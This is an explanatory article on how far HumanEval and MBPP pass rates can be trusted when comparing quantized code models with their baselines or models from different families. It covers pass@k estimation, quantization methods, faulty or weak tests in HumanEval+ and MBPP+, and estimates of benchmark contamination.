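# How reliable HumanEval and MBPP are for comparing compressed models and models from different families

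## What do HumanEval and MBPP measure, and what does quantization do to a model?

HumanEval and MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) are two sets of short Python exercises that researchers use to measure how well a large language model writes code. The model reads a description of a small function and writes the function, and a second program runs the result on a few tests with known answers. The score is a pass rate, which is the estimated chance that a program the model writes for a problem passes all of that problem's tests, averaged over the problems. OpenAI released HumanEval in July 2021, and Google Research released MBPP a month later. Researchers still use both to rank models and to check whether a model works as well after compression as it did before. The compression is usually quantization, which means storing the model's numbers with fewer bits.

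### The two problem sets

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, built HumanEval to test Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on Python code from the code-sharing site GitHub. They wrote all 164 problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large fraction of GitHub, which already holds solutions to problems from many sources, including more than ten public repositories of answers to the contest site Codeforces. Each problem gives the model a signature (the line with the function's name and inputs) and a docstring (a description in English, often with examples). Each also has a reference solution and, on average, 7.7 tests, which the model doesn't get.

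Running tests needed justification because researchers had mostly graded generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution, often with BLEU, a machine-translation measure of overlapping word sequences. But two programs can do the same thing with almost no lines in common, and one wrong character can break a program that otherwise matches the reference. Chen and colleagues found that incorrect programs from Codex often had higher BLEU scores than correct ones.

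MBPP is larger than HumanEval and less polished. For *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) had Google crowdworkers with basic Python knowledge write 974 problems, each with a one-function solution and three tests. The problems suit entry-level programmers, and the median reference solution is five lines long. In a random sample of 100 problems, 58 were mathematical and 43 involved lists. The team set aside 500 problems for testing, 374 for fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), ten as worked examples for the prompt and the rest for validation. Some descriptions were too vague to work from; one asked only for the number of squares in a rectangle. The team therefore edited and checked 426 problems by hand, and a published "MBPP" score can now refer to any of several subsets.

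Unlike HumanEval's prompt, MBPP's includes the three tests used to judge the solution. In an example on the dataset's page, Hugging Face's *Mostly Basic Python Problems*, the task is to find the elements that two lists share, and the required function name, `similar_elements`, appears only in the tests. Including all three tests gave little advantage in 2021. Austin and colleagues' largest model solved only three more problems with all three in the prompt than with one.

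### One problem, from prompt to verdict

Problem 31 in OpenAI's HumanEval dataset is to write a function called `is_prime`. The docstring has a one-sentence description, that the function should return true for primes and false otherwise, and seven examples. The last example is that `is_prime(1)` is False.

The model continues this text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Generation stops when the model starts something new at the left margin, such as another function or a class, because it would otherwise keep writing unrelated code. The evaluation harness, the software that runs the benchmark, then joins the prompt and the completion into one program and calls the function on the test inputs. OpenAI's *human eval*, the original harness, records each program as passed, timed out or failed. There is no partial credit, so a program that passes 12 of the 13 `is_prime` tests scores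 the same as one that passes none.

Harnesses for chat models need extra steps. EvalScope, a more recent harness, puts an instruction before the docstring and extracts the code from the model's formatted answer. By default, it allows four seconds per problem.

Chen and colleagues printed eight answers to `is_prime` from the 12-billion-parameter version of Codex, and three passed. One of the five failures was a to-do comment with no code. The other four all looked for divisors starting from 2, found none for the number 1, and returned True. A single test, on the input 1, separates those four programs from correct ones, and the docstring already gave the expected result for that input.

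Only five of the 13 tests use new inputs. Seven repeat the docstring's examples, and another repeats the input 11. No test uses 0, and one of the three programs that passed returns True for 0, which is not a prime. HumanEval+ and MBPP+, later versions of the two benchmarks, add many more tests per problem to address gaps like this.

### Decoding and pass@k

Codex could give several answers to one prompt because a language model can choose its tokens at random. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so in principle the same prompt always yields the same program. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts those probabilities. Sampling is nearly greedy when the temperature is close to 0, and higher values give unlikely tokens a better chance.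 The eight `is_prime` answers came from sampling at temperature 0.8.

This is why the pass rate has a number attached. Pass@1 is the chance that one program passes, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k programs does. An evaluator could measure pass@5 by drawing five programs per problem and checking whether any passes, but that gives a bare yes or no for each problem, and a noisy average. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of programs (they used 200), count the c programs that pass, and compute for each problem

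pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

and then average over the problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is therefore the share of all possible k-program selections that contain nothing but failures.

If 3 of 10 programs pass (n = 10, c = 3), the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30 for k = 1, which is the share of programs that passed. For k = 5, there are C(7, 5) = 21 ways to pick five failures and C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick any five programs, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917.

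Chen and colleagues' estimator is unbiased. If p is the true chance that a single program passes, any k of the n independent programs all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the share of selections in which all k fail has that same expected value. Using the measured 0.30 to compute 1 − 0.7⁵ gives 0.832, but Chen and colleagues show that this method's estimates are too low on average. It puts each program back in the pool before drawing the next, so one failed program can count several times.

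Pass@k is calculated for each problem before averaging, because averaging first can give a very different result. Chen and colleagues give three sample problems that Codex passed with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, for a mean pass@1 of 0.36. If those probabilities stay fixed, ten attempts nearly always solve the first problem, solve the second 84% of the time and solve the third 5% of the time, for a mean pass@10 of 0.63. Treating every problem as equally hard, with a 0.36 chance of success per attempt, would give 0.99. A model's pass@10 therefore depends on how its successes are spread over the problems, and it can't be calculated from the overall pass@1 alone.

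Scores depend heavily on k. Codex scored 28.8% on HumanEval at pass@1 and 72.3% at pass@100. The best temperature also depends on k. For a smaller Codex model, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since a hundred attempts help only if they differ. In the original MBPP results, Austin and colleagues reported that their largest model solved 59.6% of the problems, but they counted a problem as solved if any of 80 samples passed. Only about 15% of the individual samples passed, and that is the figure to compare with a modern pass@1.

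Under greedy decoding, the model generates one program per problem, and pass@1 is the percentage of problems it solves. Each HumanEval problem is therefore worth 0.61 percentage points, and each of MBPP's 500 test problems is worth 0.2.

### What an accurate pass rate leaves out

Suppose the tests were perfect. The score would still cover a narrow skill, namely writing one short, self-contained Python function from a clear description.

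HumanEval and MBPP barely measure speed. The reference solution to `is_prime` tries every divisor up to n − 2, which takes 13,438 divisions for the prime 13,441. One of the Codex answers stops at the square root and skips even numbers, so it needs only 58. Both pass, because speed affects the result only when a program is slow enough to hit the time limit. The tests compare only return values, so they do not measure readability or security. Chen and colleagues warned that models like Codex can suggest insecure code. For the qualities that tests miss, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks*, point to other methods, such as the efficiency benchmarks EffiBench and Mercury, and review by people who do not know which model wrote each program.

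The two benchmarks also don't require a model to navigate a large codebase or even follow a long specification. Chen and colleagues tested long specifications separately, with artificial problems that chained simple string operations such as "convert the string to lowercase". Each added operation cut Codex's pass rate by a factor of two to three. Codex is long obsolete, but the experiment shows that a model can manage individual steps and still fail to combine them. Debugging is another separate skill. *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) selected code models by their HumanEval results and then ran its own evaluation of how well they repair faulty programs.

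### How quantization works

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and that the model multiplies with its inputs. Developers commonly release them at 16 bits each, often in a format called BF16. At that precision, the 7-billion-parameter version of the code model CodeLlama needs about 13 gigabytes of memory and the 34-billion version needs 60 to 70, according to Nyamsuren (2024) in *Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models for Code Generation on Low-Resource Language Benchmarks*. The laptop in Nyamsuren's experiments had 16 gigabytes. At four bits per weight, seven billion weights need about 3.5 gigabytes.

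Fewer bits mean fewer possible values: b bits can distinguish 2^b levels, so four bits allow 16. The simplest method is round-to-nearest, which Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, define for a group of weights x as

Q = round((x − z) / s), with z = min(x) and s = (max(x) − min(x)) / (2^b − 1).

The zero point z is the value that gets the code 0, and the scale s is the distance between neighbouring levels. The computer stores a small integer Q for each weight, plus one s and one z for the whole group, and recovers an approximate weight as s·Q + z.

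The weights −0.30, −0.05, 0.12 and 0.60 span 0.90, so quantizing them as one group gives a scale of 0.90/3 = 0.30 at two bits and 0.90/15 = 0.06 at four.

| Original weight | 2-bit code | Restored | 4-bit code | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| −0.05 | 1 | 0.00 | 4 | −0.06 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.00 | 7 | 0.12 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 0.60 | 15 | 0.60 |

At two bits, the middle weights become identical, so the model loses whatever their difference contributed. At four bits, the largest error is 0.01.

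If the 0.60 were 6.0 instead, the four-bit scale would grow to 0.42, and both middle weights would be reconstructed as 0.12. One outlier reduces the precision of its whole group, which is why quantization methods keep the groups small. Kurtić and colleagues use 128 weights per group for their 4-bit models. If the scale and the zero point take 16 bits each, they add a quarter of a bit per weight.

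Quantization can be applied to a model's weights and also to its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each input. The usual shorthand gives the bits for both, so W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8 means 8 bits for each. The suffixes INT and FP mark whether the 8-bit numbers are integers or floating-point numbers. Quantizing the activations as well as the weights lets the hardware multiply in low precision, but activations are harder to round because some are up to 100 times larger than the average.

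Many methods also need calibration data, a sample of text that they run through the model to measure how large its activations get and which rounding errors do damage. Kurtić and colleagues could calibrate the 8-bit integer version of an 8-billion-parameter model on random tokens, but with 4-bit weights random tokens lowered accuracy, so they switched to a proper dataset. Two models with the same "W4A16" label can therefore differ in quality because they were calibrated on different text.

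Four names come up often in the literature. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and Hoefler, 2022) adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the rounding of earlier ones, using approximate second-order information (how sharply the error curves as a weight changes). *AWQ* (2023) rescales channels of weights before rounding to protect the most influential ones, roughly 1% of the total, which it finds by the size of the activations they multiply. NF4 is a 4-bit format whose 16 levels are closer together near zero, where most weights lie. GGUF is a file format for models that run in llama.cpp, a program that works on ordinary computers without a graphics card.

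All of these apply to a model after training. GPTQ remains a standard point of comparison. *G²PTQ* (2026), for example, reports the results of its newer method alongside those of GPTQ and the uncompressed BF16 baseline.

Other ways to shrink a model include pruning, which removes weights or whole blocks of weights that seem to contribute little, and distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one.

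### Two uses of the scores

People who rank models treat the pass rate as a measure of general coding ability and base practical decisions on it. *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* chose its code models by pass rate. Nyamsuren also relied partly on pass rates, using a leaderboard built from HumanEval and its translations into other programming languages.

People who compress models use the same number to argue that the model has lost little or nothing. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Kurtić and colleagues report 67.3% on HumanEval for the baseline, 67.1% after 4-bit GPTQ and 63.0% after 4-bit AWQ. GPTQ also scored higher on MBPP, with 65.8% to AWQ's 62.8%. Yet *Is Quantization a Deal-breaker?* (2025), a study of quantized code models, chose AWQ over GPTQ partly because AWQ had kept more accuracy in an earlier MBPP test. Kurtić and colleagues attribute such reversals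 mainly to better settings and calibration data for GPTQ.

Models from different families differ in their training data, the prompt format they expect and how they lay out an answer, and any of these can change a score for reasons that have little to do with coding skill. A compressed model shares nearly all of these traits with its original, so the comparison is much cleaner. But the differences in score are small, and a gap of two points on HumanEval is about three problems.

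## Do the tests catch wrong programs?

Faulty tests alone can produce a gap of three problems between two models. A wrong program can pass every test for its problem (a false pass), and a correct program can fail one (a false fail). Both errors occur on HumanEval and MBPP, and more often for some models than others.

HumanEval's problem 58 is to return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows a wrong answer from ChatGPT that passes all the original tests. The program finds the shared elements and sorts them correctly, but its last line converts the sorted list to a set and back to remove duplicates that are already gone. A Python set doesn't keep its elements in sorted order, so the returned list can be out of order.

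The bug doesn't show up in the original tests because they mostly use short lists of small numbers, such as [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2]. The standard Python interpreter keeps a small set in a table with eight slots and places each integer by its remainder after division by eight. So 2, 3 and 4 happen to come out in order, but 8 has a remainder of 0 and comes out first. With [6, 8, 1] as both lists, the program returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

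A test checks only one input. If a program is wrong on 5% of inputs and the tests are random draws, it passes three tests 86% of the time and eight tests 66%. A few dozen more random tests would probably expose it, but finding rarer errors takes well-chosen inputs. HumanEval+ averages 764 tests per problem, and if those were random, a program that is wrong on one input in a thousand would still pass them all 47% of the time.

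### How EvalPlus adds tests

Liu and colleagues made HumanEval+ with EvalPlus, their software for adding tests to an existing benchmark. EvalPlus first prompts ChatGPT for about 30 new inputs per problem. The prompt contains the reference solution, a few existing test inputs and a request for difficult cases. A language model is useful here because some problems need inputs with a particular structure, such as palindromes, which a random generator would rarely produce.

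EvalPlus then expands these seed inputs through type-aware mutation. It picks an input at random and makes a small change suited to its data type. A number goes up or down by one, a string loses or repeats a piece, and a list loses an item, repeats one or gains an altered copy of one. Valid results join the pool and can be mutated again. This produced 1,000 more inputs per problem. To exclude inputs that solutions aren't required to handle, the team wrote preconditions, such as "n must be greater than 0", for 83 of the 164 problems.

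EvalPlus generates the expected outputs by running a reference solution, then compares them with the model's outputs on the same inputs. Because the reference solution defines what counts as correct, the team reimplemented all 164 HumanEval reference solutions and found that 18 of the originals were defective. Ten had wrong logic, five mishandled edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. The reference solution for problem 124, which checks whether a date is valid, rejected the 31st of every month because it lacked a pair of brackets, and none of the original tests exposed the mistake.

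Speed also matters more than in the original. On each test, a program may take up to four times as long as the reference solution or 200 milliseconds, whichever is longer.

Running hundreds of tests per problem is slow, so EvalPlus has an optional last step that picks a small subset of tests that still meets some requirement. Liu and colleagues tried three requirements: running every branch of the reference solution, detecting small bugs planted in it, and detecting wrong programs that other models had written.

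| Tests used | Average per problem | GPT-4's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Enough to run every branch | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Enough to detect the planted bugs | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Enough to detect other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| All three requirements | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% |

(The original average is 9.6 because four problems have over 100 randomly generated checks each. Without those checks it is 7.3.)

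Sixteen well-chosen tests catch nearly as many wrong programs as 764. Tests chosen only to run every branch of the reference solution catch few more, because a program can be wrong without taking an unusual path.

### How far pass rates fell

With stricter tests, the number of problems GPT-4 solved fell from 145 to 125. Almost every score fell for the 26 models that Liu and colleagues tested, by up to 23.1% of its original value for greedy pass@1 and up to 28.9% for pass@100. With a hundred attempts, a problem counts as solved if even one wrong program passes the tests.

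Some models ranked differently on HumanEval+ than on HumanEval. Under greedy decoding, ChatGPT tied with WizardCoder-CodeLlama on HumanEval and solved three more problems than Phind-CodeLlama, another open model built on CodeLlama. On HumanEval+, ChatGPT solved two fewer problems than WizardCoder-CodeLlama and six fewer than Phind-CodeLlama. Among lower-scoring models, SantaCoder overtook a 6.7-billion-parameter version of InCoder, and Vicuna-7B overtook a smaller InCoder, each by one problem.

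These reversals are weaker evidence than they look. Liu and colleagues also estimated pass@1 more reliably by sampling 200 programs per problem from each of these models, and none of the four pairs changes order on those estimates. For example, Phind-CodeLlama leads ChatGPT by 2.2 points on HumanEval and 4.5 on HumanEval+. The extra tests changed the size of the gap, but the reversals occurred between models with nearly equal scores.

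EvalPlus later produced MBPP+, which has 35 times as many tests as MBPP. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024), a report on a new family of code models, gives scores for 13 models on HumanEval, MBPP and their extended versions. Scores fell by 6.8 to 14.1 points from MBPP to MBPP+. CodeLlama-7B scored higher than StarCoderBase-15B on MBPP (52.1% to 50.6%) but lower on MBPP+ (41.6% to 43.6%). CodeLlama-7B also solved seven more problems than StarCoderBase-15B on HumanEval, but both scored 25.6% on HumanEval+.

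Even models from one family can shift. CodeLlama-34B was three points ahead of CodeLlama-13B on MBPP, and both scored 52.4% on MBPP+.

### Right programs that fail

Adding tests doesn't help when an existing test is wrong. Lozhkov and colleagues give the example of `empty_dit`, an MBPP problem that asks whether all dictionaries in a list are empty. One test uses the list [{1,2}, {}, {}]. In Python, {1,2} is a set, not a dictionary, so every dictionary in that list is empty and the literal answer is True. They write that the test rejects any correct program, which makes sense only if the expected answer is False, but their listing prints True. The tests also miss a bug in the usual solution, which checks whether every item is empty instead of only the dictionaries. It wrongly returns False for [{}, {}, [1]], where the only non-empty item is a list.

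In *MHPP*, Dai, Lu and colleagues (2024) examined the errors that strong models such as GPT-4 made on MBPP. They traced 18.82% of the errors to faults in the benchmark: 10.59% to unclear descriptions and 8.23% to missing constraints or wrong tests. Those percentages would fit 16, nine and seven errors out of 85, so the audit was probably small. They are also shares of the errors rather than of the problems, so for a model that fails a fifth of MBPP, 18.82% of its errors would be just under 4% of the benchmark.

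EvalPlus dealt with some of these faults by dropping problems. Lozhkov and colleagues used a version of MBPP+ with 399 of the 427 problems in MBPP's hand-checked subset. By 2026 MBPP+ had 378 problems, so "MBPP+", like "MBPP", can refer to different sets of problems.

Some problem statements are still ambiguous. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) list 12 MBPP problems that they judged ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Problem 294 asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and strings. Claude Sonnet 4.5's solutions consistently returned the largest number, but the tests require the largest integer and ignore decimals.

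Sampling more programs doesn't always help. Richter and Papadakis drew ten programs per problem from each of three models. All ten programs from a model behaved identically and failed on 10% to 16% of MBPP+ problems and about 3% of HumanEval+ problems. Some of these failures are ordinary mistakes, so the figures don't measure ambiguity alone. But when a problem is ambiguous, a model that always chooses one reasonable reading can fail every time, while a model that chooses the reading the tests are based on passes. This is probably less common on HumanEval because most of its docstrings include worked examples.

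### Faults in HumanEval+ and MBPP+

The extended tests have errors of their own, and two audits from November 2026 give an idea of how many.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, solve 540 problems from HumanEval+ and MBPP+ twice, after excluding two problems whose reference solutions failed their own tests. In the first run, 85 programs failed the original or extended tests, and 56 of those had passed the original tests. Taken at face value, the original tests missed about two thirds of the wrong programs, but Haiku had those tests in its prompt, which makes them easier to pass.

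But many of these programs may not be wrong. Over both runs, 110 programs passed the original tests and failed the extended ones. Two AI models rated them and agreed that 68 failed because of behaviour that the problem statement doesn't specify. In such cases the extended tests require whatever the reference solution does. If all 68 are acceptable answers, the original tests missed 42 of 102 wrong programs, or 41%, and the extended tests failed 68 of 978 correct ones, or 7%. These figures are rough, because no human checked the ratings and one of the two raters was the AI agent that ran the study. They suggest that HumanEval+ and MBPP+ remove false passes but also introduce new false fails.

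The second audit, reported in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), used a dataset that Jin and Chen had built from HumanEval, MBPP and a smaller collection to test AI code reviewers. Farrag ran the dataset's programs against the strongest public tests available. The reference programs failed on 17 of 164 HumanEval problems and eight of 91 MBPP problems. The stronger tests also had flaws. They expected the wrong output for three programs, and the reference program for HumanEval's problem 141 passed the HumanEval+ tests despite a defect. On one problem, the MBPP+ reference solution had the same bug as the original.

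Farrag also compared reference programs that had passed the audit with rewrites proposed by AI reviewers. In 82 cases, covering 28 programs, the two gave different outputs on a generated input. The problem statement allowed that input in 64 cases, and it supported the rewrite's output in 57 of these and the reference program's in two. These inputs were typically very large integers, non-English characters or negative numbers.

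The same audit found a much cruder failure in Jin and Chen's dataset, whose MBPP tests defined their checks but never called them. Every program that loaded therefore passed, including 252 with deliberate bugs. Once Farrag called the checks, none of the buggy programs passed. A high pass rate alone would not have revealed this fault, which was in the derived dataset and not in MBPP.

### What test errors do to a comparison

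Let p be the share of a model's programs that are right, f the share of its wrong programs that pass, and e the share of its right programs that fail. A program can pass because it is right and avoids a false fail, or because it is wrong and gets a false pass, so

observed pass rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)f = f + p(1 − e − f).

If two models have the same f and e, the first f cancels when we subtract one score from the other:

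observed gap = (p₁ − p₂)(1 − e − f).

With e = 0.02 and f = 0.20, a true gap of four points shrinks to 3.1 points in the measured scores. The better model still scores higher as long as e + f is less than 1.

The order can reverse if f differs. Suppose that the first model writes right programs 70% of the time and the second 66%, with e = 0.02 for both. If f is 0.20 for the first and 0.30 for the second, their observed pass rates are

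0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.746
0.66 × 0.98 + 0.34 × 0.30 = 0.749

and the worse model leads. The switch happens once the second model's f passes about 0.29. A difference in f has less effect on strong models, because they write fewer wrong programs. At p = 0.95, ten extra points of f raise the score by only half a point, though the true gaps between such models are also small.

Liu and colleagues' greedy results allow a rough estimate of f for real models. Converting their percentages into problems and treating HumanEval+ as the truth gives the following:

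| Model | Pass HumanEval | Pass HumanEval+ | False passes / wrong programs | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 | 125 | 20 / 39 | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 120 | 104 | 16 / 60 | 27% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 120 | 106 | 14 / 58 | 24% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 117 | 110 | 7 / 54 | 13% |
| StarCoder | 56 | 48 | 8 / 116 | 7% |

GPT-4 has the highest f, probably because a strong model's wrong programs are often nearly right, and a nearly right program fails only on unusual inputs. When the stronger model has the higher f, weak tests can widen the gap between two models instead of shrinking it. For example, GPT-4 leads StarCoder by 54.3 points on HumanEval and by 46.9 on HumanEval+. Strength doesn't fully explain f, since ChatGPT's is twice as high as Phind-CodeLlama's even though the two models are fairly close in strength. The counts are small, so the exact values mean little.

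*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) at first seems to show the opposite. They sampled at least 200 programs per problem on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+, then ran the extended tests on the programs that passed the original ones. Weaker models' passing programs were more often wrong across several families, including Llama 3.1 and Cohere's Command models.

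Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong, while f is the share of wrong programs that pass. Weaker models write more wrong programs, so more of their passes are false even when f is the same. With f = 0.20 and e = 0, about 5% of passes are false for a model that is right 80% of the time, and 23% for one that is right 40% of the time. So the result doesn't show that weaker models have a higher f. But the researchers also found that a subset of problems with poor tests accounts for most of the effect, so two models with the same true pass rate can have different values of f if one makes more of its mistakes on those problems.

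### Is equal f a fair assumption?

The share of wrong programs that pass the original tests differs between families. CodeLlama-7B and StarCoderBase-15B each wrote 42 programs that passed HumanEval+ and 122 that failed, but 13 of CodeLlama's wrong programs passed the original tests, compared with six of StarCoderBase's. Different families can also interpret an ambiguous problem differently, so e can differ too.

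The assumption is safer when comparing a model with its compressed copy. If both write the same program for a problem, a faulty test gives both the same result, so it can affect the comparison only on problems where compression changed the program.

Dong's two runs of the same model give some idea of how steady false passes are. If we again take the extended tests as correct, 56 of 85 wrong programs were false passes in the first run and 54 of 85 in the second. All 54 were on problems that had also produced a false pass in the first run. This is a favourable case for steadiness, because a compressed copy differs from its original more than a model differs from itself between runs. None of these studies measured f for a compressed model and its baseline.

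There is reason to expect some difference between a baseline and its compressed copy. Suppose compression makes a model occasionally mishandle edge cases that the original tests don't check. A baseline with p = 0.70, e = 0.02 and f = 0.20 scores 74.6%. If the copy gets two more problems in every hundred wrong and all of those wrong programs pass, its p falls to 0.68 and its f rises to 0.25, but its score is still 74.6%, so the original tests don't detect any of the loss.

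Severe compression could have the opposite effect. In Liu and colleagues' results, f is about 16% for CodeLlama with 34 billion parameters, 10% with 13 billion and 6% with 7 billion, which suggests that weaker models in a family make cruder mistakes. If severe compression also makes a model's mistakes cruder, more of its wrong programs will fail the original tests, and the score will exaggerate the loss.

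Evaluators can check for either effect by running the compressed model and its baseline on HumanEval and HumanEval+ and counting the programs that pass only the original tests. If the compressed model has clearly more of these, the original tests probably miss part of the damage from compression.

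## How much of a score comes from leaked problems?

Even perfect tests would pass a program that the model had memorised. HumanEval and MBPP have been on the web since 2021, and language models learn largely from web text, so a model may have been trained on the problems and their solutions. This is called contamination, and it can raise one model's score more than another's.

Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, describe three ways a benchmark can leak into a model. The training data can contain direct copies of the problems or synthetic problems that resemble them, and developers can choose between versions of a model by their benchmark scores.

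### Three routes into a model

Matton and colleagues searched public GitHub code for each HumanEval prompt and found every one at least 43 times, with a median of 99, often in copies of the whole dataset. They also gave an unnamed commercial model shortened HumanEval prompts that no longer specified the task, and it returned the exact reference solutions, which is hard to explain without memorisation. Testing a model online can also leak problems, because it sends them to the model's provider, which may later train on a sample of those requests.

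Benchmark problems can leak through synthetic data because developers train code models on exercises that other models wrote. Matton and colleagues compared two such datasets with the benchmarks using embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Most HumanEval prompts had a close match in evol-instruct, a popular set of about 110,000 generated exercises. When the team added evol-instruct to the fine-tuning data of Command R, a model from their company, Cohere, the model's score rose by 9% on HumanEval and 2% on MBPP. Its score did not change on LBPP, a new set of problems that the team had written.

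This doesn't prove that evol-instruct contains copies. The number of short, self-contained exercises is limited, so a large enough dataset may cover most of them by accident. LBPP is also harder, so a real but modest improvement on easy problems might not raise a model's LBPP score.

The third route needs no leaked text. Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and release one. Suppose that ten checkpoints are equally good, that their HumanEval scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points, and that the developers release the one with the highest score. On average, the published score will be about three points above the mean of the ten. Matton and colleagues did not test this route directly, but argue for it from how models changed rank on LBPP.

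### A new problem set

LBPP (Less Basic Python Problems) has 161 problems in the style of HumanEval. Its writers had experience of competitive programming, and could take inspiration only from their own ideas or from textbooks that aren't freely available online. Reviewers rejected about a third of the proposals as unoriginal, too easy or ambiguous. All 28 models that the team tested scored lower on LBPP than on HumanEval or MBPP, and some changed places:

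| Model | HumanEval | Rank | LBPP | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 92% | 1 | 50% | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 3 | 64% | 1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 77% | 8 | 34% | 14 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 74% | 11 | 42% | 7 |

The drop in scores on LBPP is weak evidence of contamination, because the writers had to find problems that a strong Cohere model couldn't solve. The changes in rank are stronger evidence. Mistral Large led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by four points on HumanEval but trailed it by 14 points, or about 23 problems, on LBPP. However, a harder test can also reorder models without any leak if some of them are good mainly at easy problems. Overall, scores on the old and new sets were strongly correlated.

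### Searching the training data

A more direct method is to search the training data for the answers, which is possible only when the data are public. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched the code in two public collections, the Pile (used to train the Pythia and CodeGen-NL models) and the Stack (used to train StarCoderBase).

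For each reference solution, they moved a window of the same length through the data one character at a time and scored each match by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. They then ran the 500 closest matches through Dolos, a plagiarism detector for student programs. Dolos compares the structure of two programs and ignores variable names and indentation. The final score, out of 100, was the higher of the two scores.

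Each measure detected copies that the other missed. A copy of one MBPP solution with most of the program commented out scored 91 for text similarity and 0 for structural similarity. A function with the same structure as another solution but different names scored 79 for text and 93 for structure.

Riddell and colleagues counted a solution as seen only if it scored 100:

| Benchmark | Solutions seen in the Pile | Solutions seen in the Stack |
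|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 12.2% | 18.9% |
| MBPP | 3.6% | 20.8% |

The Stack had already been filtered for text from both benchmarks. The true shares could be higher, because the search covered only part of each collection and looked for only one correct solution per problem. But some matches are false. For example, the search matched the MBPP solution for counting positive numbers to a function that counts numbers of zero or less.

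Models did far better on problems whose solutions resembled something in their training data. The largest StarCoderBase model, with 15.5 billion parameters, solved 72% of the MBPP problems in the top tenth for similarity and 22% of those in the bottom tenth. The largest CodeGen-NL model solved 48% and 6%, respectively.

### Leaked, or just easy?

That gap could arise without any memorisation. Simple programs are more likely to appear somewhere in a large body of code, and they are also easier to write. Riddell and colleagues therefore checked how a model that had not trained on the Stack did on the problems with solutions there. Of the 104 such problems in MBPP, only two also had a perfect match in the Pile, so CodeGen-NL makes a good control. (Its figure for the other 396 problems follows from its overall score of 19.6%.)

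| Model | 104 problems seen in the Stack | Other 396 problems |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-15.5B, trained on the Stack | 71.2% | 33.8% |
| CodeGen-NL-16B, trained on the Pile | 11.5% | 21.7% |

If the 104 problems were easier, CodeGen-NL should have done better on them too, but it did worse.

StarCoderBase scored 41.6% on MBPP. If it had done no better on the 104 leaked problems than on the rest, it would have scored 33.8%, so the leak added roughly eight points. If the leaked problems are about twice as hard as the rest, as CodeGen-NL's results suggest, the leak added closer to 11. The leak also widened StarCoderBase's lead over CodeGen-NL, which was 22 points on all of MBPP but only 12 on the other 396 problems.

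The same check doesn't work for HumanEval. Of its 20 problems with solutions in the Pile, 16 also had solutions in the Stack, so neither group of models can serve as a control for the other.

A leaked solution also doesn't guarantee a pass. StarCoderBase failed some problems whose solutions appeared ten or more times in its training data, perhaps because the code wasn't next to a description of the problem. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of models with public training data, reports that the data contained all of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, yet the model scored higher on GSM8K after the developers removed the copies. This is probably because the copies had a different format from the test.

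Score gains from leaked problems can also fade. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), a small Qwen model's GSM8K score jumped when it trained on leaked problems, then fell with further training to the level of a model that had not trained on them. The share of problems that leaked is therefore a poor guide to how many points a model gained.

### Rephrased copies

Estimates of how many problems leaked vary widely with the method. Dai and colleagues report that 65.4% of MBPP's test problems are contaminated, about three times the share that Riddell and colleagues found in the Stack. Dai's team used a tool that searches Bing for each problem description and flags the problem if more than 70% of the text matches by a token-level similarity score. A match shows that the text is online but doesn't show that any particular model trained on it. The figure is plausible because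 MBPP's writers were allowed to consult websites, and Dai and colleagues found many of the problems on sites such as GeeksforGeeks.

Developers usually filter their training data by looking for shared runs of words or tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026), for example, describes a search for runs of eight tokens and acknowledges that it won't find paraphrased or translated problems. In the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), exact matching and eight-token matching found none of HumanEval in the developers' datasets, but a search by meaning, with a language model judging the candidates, found between 3.0% and 12.8% of it in three of those datasets.

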